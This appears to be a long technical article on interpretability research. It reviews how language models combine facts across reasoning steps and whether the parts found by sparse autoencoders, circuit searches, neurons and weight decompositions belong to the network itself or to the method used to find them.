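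Zhang and Chen then designed a family of looped models, called Baton, that passes the intermediate entity to the second loop as a token's initial vector. Two of the three versions answered these questions almost perfectly when trained to predict only the answers. When Baton was instead trained to predict every token of its training text, as language models are, its accuracy on the new questions rose and then declined. The decline came from the second step. The model could still recall both facts, so further training had damaged the connection between them.

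Models can fail to combine two facts even when both are in the prompt, so storage can't always be the problem. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which the prompt gives three people's birth years and states that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them. The model is asked for the birth year of someone in the second group, so it has to follow one link and look up one year. Guessing among the three years gives 33.3% accuracy. Of the models in the study, which had up to 8 billion parameters and trained on up to a trillion tokens, only the largest transformers did better, at about 50%. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of that advantage.

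Changing the wording, the answer format or the subject of the question made no real difference. These models are small and lightly trained by commercial standards, so the result is about how late in pretraining the ability appears, and a much larger model may well have it. The result is still striking because the lookup alone takes little more than the matching and copying that induction heads do.

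### Two routes to a correct answer

Khandelwal and Pavlick also studied how Llama 3 3B reaches correct answers. They kept only questions for which it got every step and the combination right, which left 12 tasks with enough examples. They then used the logit lens to look for the intermediate answer. They scored each candidate by its reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the lens ranks its first token at the top of the vocabulary, 0.5 if second and 0.1 if tenth.

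On the antonym task, the lens showed the English antonym in the middle layers before it showed the Spanish word, which Khandelwal and Pavlick call compositional processing. On the film task, the model gave the director's birth year without the lens ever showing the director's name. Khandelwal and Pavlick call this direct, or idiomatic, processing. Merullo and colleagues also used "idiomatic" for a model that handles each task in its own way. The two kinds of processing were fairly distinct, with the intermediate answer's best score either below 0.1 or at least 0.5 in 82% of examples.

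Tasks that look alike to a person could show different signatures of processing. Adding 10 and doubling, for example, had a different signature from adding 100 and doubling. The kind of processing also did little to predict success, since accuracy correlated only weakly across tasks with how visible the intermediate answer was (r² = 0.22). The intermediate answer was often visible even when the model got the combination wrong.

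What predicted the processing better was the geometry of the task. For each task, Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for a single vector $d$ that leads from the input to the answer:

$$e_x + d \approx u_{g(f(x))}$$

Here $e_x$ is the average initial vector of the input's tokens, and $u_{g(f(x))}$ is the vector that the output matrix uses to score the answer's first token. They fitted $d$ on 100 examples, then measured how closely the two sides pointed in the same direction on the remaining examples. The intermediate answer tended to be less visible when the fit was better (r² = 0.65). Four other models gave similar results, with r² between 0.61 and 0.75.

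This correlation is based on about a dozen tasks, three of which begin with the same antonym step. An offset can also fit well without leading to the right answer. For example, most directors were born in the twentieth century, so if the vectors for different years are similar, an offset that leads from any film to a typical year would score well. The measure may therefore partly reflect how similar a task's answers are.

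Another doubt about the direct cases is that the intermediate answer could be present in a form the lens can't read. "Martin" in the lens's output is taken as a sign of Martin Scorsese, which is a much less specific clue than an antonym. Khandelwal and Pavlick repeated the analysis with a version of Patchscopes and found broadly similar processing, but the correlation with geometry fell to 0.30.

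They also patched activations between tasks that share a first step. Suppose the model is giving the Spanish for the opposite of "up", and the patch comes from a run in which it gives the German for the opposite of "hot". If the activation carries "cold", the Spanish word for "cold" should become more likely. Across the antonym tasks, the score of the original answer fell by 0.95 on average, and the score of the expected new answer rose by 0.20. But the score of the German answer from the other run rose by 0.24, so the activation carried more than the intermediate word. The causal evidence is still strongest for antonyms, because effects were smaller on the tasks about companies and patching between the arithmetic tasks gave no clear sign of an intermediate number.

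Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that a model's primitives may be whatever it has learned to represent well, and that it composes only the rest. Finding the birth year of a film's director would then be one operation for the model, although a person needs two. A researcher who listed the parts by analysing the task would include a director lookup that the model doesn't use here. The direct mapping from films to their directors' birth years would also be task-specific, since hardly any other task needs it.

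### Ruling out a stored answer

A small gap would be weak evidence of composition, partly because a model could answer every combined question correctly and directly if its training text contained the answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku had a direct link from Dallas to Austin alongside its path through Texas.

Biran and colleagues tried to remove such cases by deleting one piece of the prompt at a time. If a model still answers "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is", it doesn't need the full question. This happened for 10–14% of their 82,020 prompts, depending on the model. The filter removes prompts that a model can answer from general associations, but not those where it has memorised the complete question with its answer.

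Tests with invented facts are better at ruling out memorisation. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models fine-tuned on invented facts, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, failed to combine two of those facts but could succeed with an invented fact and a real one. For example, a model might learn in fine-tuning that a fictional woman was born in Paris. If it can then name the river that flows through her birthplace, it can't have memorised the answer, because nobody had written about her before the fine-tuning.

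These successes show that models can combine facts without a stored answer, and the failures suggest that their ability to do so depends on how they learned the facts. In ordinary pretraining, a model sees a real fact in many contexts, often next to other facts about the same entity. This may make the fact available at more points in the network than a fact learned from a small set of fine-tuning examples, which could be available at only one.

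Yang and colleagues also point out that editing one of the component facts should change a model's combined answer if the model infers that answer, but not if it has stored the combined fact separately. To test this, a researcher could edit a model to name another performer for "Imagine", then ask again who the song's performer is married to. A new answer would be good evidence that the model composes the two facts. The old answer would be harder to interpret, because the edit might have changed the fact in some layers but not in those the model uses to answer the combined question.

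### Composing through written text

Written reasoning avoids much of the difficulty with layers. Once the model has written "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon", the name enters the network at the first layer as part of the text, so every layer can use it to look up the spouse. Baton's second loop receives its intermediate entity in a similar way. Biran and colleagues expect written reasoning to be far more effective than back-patching for anyone who only wants correct answers.

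Researchers have long used these written steps to study composition. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri and colleagues, 2023) examined the working that models of that time wrote down for tasks such as multi-digit multiplication. The working shows which intermediate results are wrong and which later ones depend on them. This method doesn't require a lens, but the working may not match the model's computation, as with Haiku's account of how it adds.

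Writing the steps down doesn't always close the gap. In Khandelwal and Pavlick's test, o4-mini still failed 18% of the combinations. *AgentCoMa* (2025) uses practical problems that need one common-sense step and one arithmetic step. On average, models got both steps right in 80% of problems but solved 51% of the combined problems, and the difference was as large for reasoning models as for others. The study reports this gap as 29 percentage points. As a share of the problems where models got both steps right, it would be roughly 36% (29/80) or more, since some of the correct combined answers may come from problems where the model failed a step.

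The contrast with o4-mini may come from the kind of combination each task requires. Khandelwal and Pavlick's tasks consist of two short operations in a fixed order, which are easy to write out once the model has identified them. In an everyday problem, the model also has to decide which facts matter and what to calculate.

*Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* reports a test on 18 families of maths problems that the researchers had judged to be genuine failures of composition. When they supplied both a plan and the correct intermediate answers, Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode turned off, solved 16 of the 18 at least once in eight attempts. Requiring only one success in eight attempts is lenient, but the result suggests that many of the failures came from not finding the plan or not carrying the intermediate results forward.

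In one of the remaining families, the model solved both intermediate problems in all eight attempts. Even when given both answers and the plan, it failed the full problem eight times. A larger model, gpt-oss-20b, solved it from the same information in six of eight attempts. Both are small open models, so these results don't show how large the gap is in the strongest systems of 2026. To measure that, researchers would need to give those systems the same combined questions twice, once with written reasoning and once with only the answer allowed.

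A model with no gap when it reasons in writing could still use either kind of processing within a single pass. Each written step comes from passes through the same layers, and in each pass the model has to select the next step, find the relevant earlier results in the text and perform the operation. The text can show that the model looked up the performer before the spouse, but not which heads and MLP blocks did the lookups or whether the same ones would look up a film's director.

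## Whether the parts belong to the network or to the method

Any claim that two tasks share a part depends on the units researchers use to describe the network, such as heads, neurons or features. Two tasks can appear to share more or fewer parts if researchers describe the same network in different units.

### One network, two dictionaries

Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes, each with its own direction in the activations. A sparse autoencoder could describe these activations with six units or with nine:

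| | Six units | Nine units |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | one for each colour and each shape | one for each combination |
| Active for a blue square | "blue" and "square" | "blue square" |
| Active for a blue circle | "blue" and "circle" | "blue circle" |
| Units in common | "blue" | none |

Both dictionaries reproduce the activations perfectly. A researcher using the first would report that the network has a general "blue" part for both objects, while a researcher using the second would report two specific parts. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* to explain why larger dictionaries tend to contain more specific features.

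The sparsity penalty favours a single "blue square" unit over separate "blue" and "square" units. Many autoencoders limit or penalise the number of active units, and representing a blue square takes one combined unit or two general ones. A penalty on total activation has the same effect. If the "blue" and "square" directions are perpendicular and each has length 1, the two general units have a total activation of 2, while a single unit with a direction of length 1 halfway between them has an activation of √2, or about 1.41.

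The more common a pair is, the more a combined unit for it reduces the average number of active units. Adding a "blue square" unit to the six general ones lowers that average from 2 to 1.6 if 40% of the objects are blue squares, but only to 1.98 if 2% are. A small dictionary therefore has room for only the most common combinations, if any, while a larger one can also include rarer ones.

### Incomplete and divisible dictionaries

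Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). They trained eight autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features, and also examined two published autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B.

To test for completeness, the researchers inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, a procedure they call stitching. A feature that improves the reconstruction carries information the smaller dictionary lacked. If the reconstruction gets worse, the feature duplicates information already there, and they swap it for its nearest counterparts instead. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". Where it was active, reconstruction error was higher than elsewhere by 0.59 in the smaller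 dictionary and 0.29 in the larger one.

Other features in the larger dictionaries were close to several features in a smaller one, as "blue square" is close to both "blue" and "square". To test whether such features can be broken into parts, the group trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 feature directions of the first. This meta-autoencoder had 2,304 units and used about four to represent each direction. It represented an "Einstein" feature with units for science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. Given only the descriptions of the units active for a feature, GPT-4o-mini picked that feature out of five candidates 73% of the time.

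The meta-autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the feature directions, so these units may not fully account for "Einstein". It also has its own sparsity constraint, so we have no more reason to call its units atomic than to call the original features atomic. Even if the feature's direction can be split into pieces, the network may not use them separately. One could test this by changing only the "Germany" piece and asking the model for Einstein's nationality and profession.

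### Shared structure that looks specific

A general feature can also be missing where we'd expect it. If the direction of an "algebra" feature already includes what a "mathematics" feature would contribute, the autoencoder can represent algebra texts with one fewer active feature by leaving "mathematics" inactive. Researchers call this absorption, and *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) describes it as one reason features fail to respond to texts they seem to describe. Attribution graphs for an arithmetic problem and an algebra problem might therefore show the mathematics feature only in the first, even though the network represents mathematics in both.

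Tian and colleagues measured such failures by having a language model write new texts similar to those that activate a feature. In a dictionary of a million features for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the features they tested had descriptions that scored at least 0.9 for accuracy. Of these, 82 responded to at most half of the new texts, and 23 to at most a fifth. Most features with accurate descriptions were therefore fairly reliable, but they had excluded about 80% of the sample, mainly because those features were too rare or needed more context. Features in larger dictionaries were less reliable on average.

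Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, describe a related problem they call feature sharding, in which two features write nearly the same direction but are active in different contexts, as if "colour" had split into "colour in one kind of sentence" and "colour in another". In an autoencoder for Pythia-160M, they found one feature for "the" and another for possessives such as "my" and "whose". In their sample, the first was active at 316 positions and the second at 57, and they overlapped at only seven. But when Zhang and Wang added each feature's direction to 18 prompts on which neither was active, the effects on the output were almost the same (a cosine similarity of 0.94).

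Among pairs of features with similar output directions, 21.5% were active in largely separate places. A researcher who looked only at when the features in such a pair are active would count two specific parts, while one who looked at their output directions would probably count one. A catalogue of parts should therefore compare features by their outputs as well as by when they are active.

### Another seed, another set of features

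Even fixing the dictionary's size doesn't determine which features it will contain. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in the random seed for their initial weights. When the autoencoders had about 131,000 features for one MLP block in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features recurred across seeds.

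That percentage depends on what counts as the same feature. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), which follows the same approach, pairs up the features of two autoencoders and counts a pair as shared only if the directions the features read and the directions they write both have a cosine similarity above 0.7. The percentage also depends on how many features may be active at once. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of features were stable with 64 active at a time, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256.

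A feature that doesn't recur may still reflect something in the network. Suppose the network uses a plane, and one autoencoder covers it with two perpendicular directions while another uses the same pair rotated by 45 degrees. Each feature has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with its nearest counterpart, though both autoencoders have found the same plane. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, report that many unstable features fit this description. They also find that stable features carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the next word, while unstable ones mostly respond to rare details of wording.

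This makes seed dependence less serious than the 30% figure suggests for claims about influential features, but more serious for claims about rare features, which are often the candidates for task-specific structure. Researchers may be able to identify stable features without training many autoencoders. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* reports a method that predicts stability from a single run with an AUROC of 0.87, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

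### Random directions with readable labels

An autoencoder could also return readable features without finding the ones the network uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this first on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones.

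A feature that serves one unusual task is rare, so an autoencoder may miss it and the researcher may find only the general features. This can bias the comparison between tasks in the opposite direction from absorption and sharding.

The group then compared ordinary autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B with versions whose features they had partly fixed at random. In one version, the output directions stayed at their random starting values. In the "soft-frozen" version, they could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with those values. The soft-frozen version came close to ordinary training on reconstruction (0.79 against 0.85) and on how well a language model could describe the features (0.88 against 0.90). It also did about as well on a test that edits facts through the features, such as changing the model's answer for which country Paris is in without changing its answer for the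 language spoken there.

However, a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to a random starting point can still have a similarity of about 0.6 to a true feature, so it may have learned a considerable amount in training. Completely fixed directions scored 0.57–0.62 on editing, clearly below the 0.72–0.74 for ordinary training. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of autoencoders in general. A clear description of a feature in a catalogue is therefore weak evidence that the network has a part with that function.

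### Several explanations that pass every test

Ambiguity can also arise without autoencoders. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for competing explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their first example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1.

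A researcher can explain this network by finding a circuit and then interpreting its neurons, or by proposing an algorithm and then looking for neurons that carry it out. Neither step gave a unique answer in either approach.

| What the researcher looks for | Test | Number that passed |
|---|---|---|
| A circuit | computes XOR without the rest of the network | 85 |
| An interpretation of that circuit | every neuron's activations fit a logic gate | 536 per circuit on average |
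| An algorithm | changing its intermediate values and the matching activations has the same effect on the output | both of the two tried |
| The neurons that carry it out | as for the algorithm | 159 assignments across the two algorithms |

A single neuron can be interpreted as computing different functions. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one is 1, and 1 when both are 1. If we count anything above 0.25 as "on", the neuron computes OR. If we count only values above 0.75, it computes AND. Both interpretations can work, as long as we can interpret the later neurons consistently with our choice.

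The algorithms are ambiguous because XOR has many equivalent formulas, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". These formulas have different intermediate values. To test a formula, the researchers patch some neurons' activations and check whether the output changes as the formula predicts. Both formulas they tried in this network passed for every patch.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons each, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of successful matches between an algorithm and a set of neurons rose from 8 to 3,700. The group also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

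These totals probably exaggerate the disagreement, because two circuits count as different even if one just has an extra connection. Some conflicts may also come from the vocabulary. The neuron described above counts how many inputs are 1, so if the catalogue had an entry for adding, that entry would describe it better than AND or OR. But Méloux and colleagues found that keeping only the simplest explanations still left more than one in their experiments.

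The logic gates used in the explanations were known beforehand, and many of the explanations reproduced the output perfectly. Listing the parts in advance and accounting for nearly all of the output are therefore not enough to identify how a network combines its parts. Predicting how the parts connect helps, because a researcher can't then choose an algorithm after seeing which ones fit, but two researchers could still predict different algorithms and find that both fit.

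The group also found that networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, and that the number declined significantly up to four gates. This is encouraging for the study of language models, which perform many tasks with the same weights. It also suggests testing a proposed part on several tasks together, since an interpretation that works for one may fail for another.

### When two explanations are equivalent

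Some of these rival explanations may be different descriptions of the same thing. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all those networks, so they estimate equivalence with a score they call congruity.

One test of whether two networks use the same algorithm makes variants of each by changing components outside the circuit for the task, which should leave each network's algorithm intact. It then measures how often a variant's activations are more similar to those of its own original than to those of the other network. If the two networks use the same algorithm, this should happen only about half the time, which gives a score near 1. If it always happens, the score is 0.

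Sun and Toneva tested the score on networks that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six RASP programs for this task, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each program. Networks with the same program had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 between different sorting programs but only 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so the score also reflects broad similarities between programs.

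They then applied the score to the task of choosing between two names. Average congruity was at least 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and within the Pythia family, but only 0.13 between them, which agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. A researcher who interprets a small Pythia model therefore has some reason to expect the same algorithm in a larger one.

The score can also compare tasks. GPT-2's activations when it names a word's part of speech had a congruity of 0.48 with its activations when it predicts the next token in ordinary text. Congruity was higher for closing brackets and for punctuation that ends a sentence, where grammar matters most. This method might detect reuse without requiring a choice of dictionary, though both tasks could also use the same grammatical information and process it differently.

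The method doesn't fully avoid the ambiguity, because researchers need a circuit before they can decide which components to change, and several circuits may qualify. It also compares activations after the best linear transformation between them, so it could fail to detect that two networks use the same algorithm if their encodings are very different. Lindner and colleagues' compressed sorting network might be an example, because it encoded positions differently from the original.

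### Choosing units for a purpose

Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. Méloux and colleagues discuss a similar view, that an explanation is good enough if it lets us predict or control the network, even if it is not the only one.

The purpose here is to explain new tasks using parts found on earlier ones, so a researcher could choose the dictionary that best predicts the effects of interventions on one set of tasks and then test it, unchanged, on another. If the researcher chose the dictionary after seeing the second set, the result could merely reflect that choice, because the same two tasks can look alike with a small dictionary and different with a large one.

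Causal tests help to rule out features that merely accompany a behaviour. But the fact-editing test used by Korznikov and colleagues is also causal, and partly random features did well on it. That test trains a selection over tens of thousands of features, so it can find a useful combination of units that mean little individually. In a more demanding test, researchers would name one unit and its expected effect beforehand, then compare its effect with those of random units of the same size. Replacing "_6 + _9" with "_9 + _9" in Claude 3.5 Haiku comes closer to this standard, because the researchers predicted which digit of a citation's year would change, and how.

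### Returning to neurons

Neurons have the advantage of being fixed by the architecture, so they don't depend on a second network. Researchers mostly abandoned them because many neurons respond to unrelated things, and because circuits made of neurons seemed much larger than circuits made of features. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) question whether neuron circuits are much larger.

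Earlier comparisons had used an MLP block's output, in which the block's final matrix has already combined the neurons. Arora and colleagues used the neurons' own activations instead, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller on a test of subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. When they chose the neurons with relevance patching, about 200 were enough to reproduce nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb, and ablating them removed nearly all of it. Circuits made of autoencoder features needed about as many units. The neuron circuits were somewhat larger with integrated gradients, so the choice of attribution method matters here too.

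The group also returned to the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 influential neurons in the instruction-tuned version of the model and selected 23 whose descriptions seemed meaningful. These fell into categories such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin", much like the transcoder features in Haiku. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capital of another state. Across 50 questions of this kind, changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched most answers from the capital to the state.

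The researchers picked the 23 neurons by hand and knew which groups to look for, so some resemblance to the earlier graph was likely. The interventions are more convincing, because intervening on five of the six groups changed the answer in ways that fit their proposed roles. Finding the same two steps in a different model and in different units makes it unlikely that they are artifacts of the transcoder.

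Using neurons as the parts still leaves some choices to the researcher. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Someone has to group them, and so has to decide again how large a part should be.

### Decomposing the weights

Another approach is to look for parts in the network's weights rather than its activations. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) summarises the first two versions. Attribution-based parameter decomposition splits all the weights into components that add up to the original network, and trains them so that only a few matter on any one input. Stochastic parameter decomposition takes less compute because it uses much simpler components and trains a second network to predict which ones are needed for each input.

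Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extend the stochastic version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top} + \Delta$$

Each piece $c$ reads one direction, $v_c$, and writes another, $u_c$. The remainder $\Delta$ should be small and unnecessary. On every input, removing any combination of the unneeded pieces, wholly or partly, should leave the output unchanged. Testing every combination is impossible, so the training procedure searches for the ones that change the output most.

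This requirement discourages duplicates. Suppose two pieces perform the same operation on the same input, one nominally for algebra and the other for arithmetic. On an algebra prompt, the arithmetic piece counts as unneeded, so including it must make no difference, but it would double the effect. An autoencoder can have duplicate features without this doubling because its encoder can keep one of them inactive. Bushnaq and colleagues report less splitting than in the transcoders they trained for comparison.

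The result has about 10,000 usable pieces, of which an average of 205 matter at each token position. Many have a recognisable role, and those in the attention layers typically span several heads. For example, the shift to the previous token is spread across heads in this model. A catalogue of parts may therefore be wrong to list an "attention head that does X", even when the model does perform X.

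The decomposition is still far from complete. With only the pieces judged necessary, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8–12% of its training. A search for the most damaging combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces also found worse ones the longer it ran. The average distance from the original predictions (KL divergence) rose from 0.8 after 20 search steps to 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such a search isn't necessarily desirable, but a value of 25 means the outputs have almost nothing in common with the original model's.

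Weight decomposition also has a setting that affects how general its parts are. Training adds a penalty of roughly $n \log_2(1+n)$ for a piece that matters at $n$ positions. The penalty is about 9,970 for one piece used at 1,000 positions, but about 8,970 in total for two pieces used at 500 positions each. Bushnaq and colleagues added it because some pieces had two unrelated functions, though they say they aren't sure it is the best choice. It also favours splitting a general piece into specific ones wherever the weights allow.

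Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, reduce the computation required by decomposing only what the network needs for chosen inputs and leaving the rest in one large component. They extracted the part of a four-layer model that handles CSS, a language for styling web pages, with about 7% of the computation used for the full decomposition. This is practical for studying one task, but the researcher has to choose the task before the method finds the parts. Testing for reuse would require extracting the parts for one task and checking whether they also work in another.

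### Which claims of reuse would survive

Overlap figures are the results most likely to change when the units change. The tasks Li and Subramani compared shared most MLP blocks but few neurons. Similarly, a larger dictionary could reduce the overlap between two attribution graphs without any change to the network. A figure such as "ten of 27 features" in Haiku's multilingual circuits therefore depends partly on the transcoder.

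Evidence that an intervention damages one task and spares another depends less on the method. When Sheng and Fu removed the bridge nodes from a small model, it lost accuracy on combined proofs but not on single rules. Other researchers might divide or rename those nodes, but the network would still contain something necessary for combined proofs and not for single rules. Damage to both tasks is weaker evidence that they share a part, because a large ablated unit may contain a separate part for each.

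Merullo and colleagues found that the copying heads used for both names and colours behave alike in the two tasks, which makes a shared operation plausible. But a head can contain many pieces, and one might copy names while another copies colours. Decomposing the heads' weights and removing the pieces one at a time would show whether a head contains one general copier or two specific ones.

Induction has the best evidence so far of belonging to the network rather than to the method. Researchers have found it by multiplying the matrices of attention heads, by rewriting small trained networks as programs, and, according to Bushnaq and colleagues, by decomposing the weights of a toy transformer. These methods divide a network in different ways, so it is hard to attribute the operation to any one of them. But this agreement comes from small models, and in larger ones the operation may not belong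 to particular heads.

The "_6 + _9" feature hasn't had a comparable test. Its effect on both a sum and a citation is good evidence that one direction in Haiku's activations influences the last digit in both settings. Training with another seed or a larger dictionary might split that direction into several features, including one for sums and one for citations. If changing each of these features still altered the last digit in both settings, the shared operation would belong to the network, and only the number of features would depend on the method.
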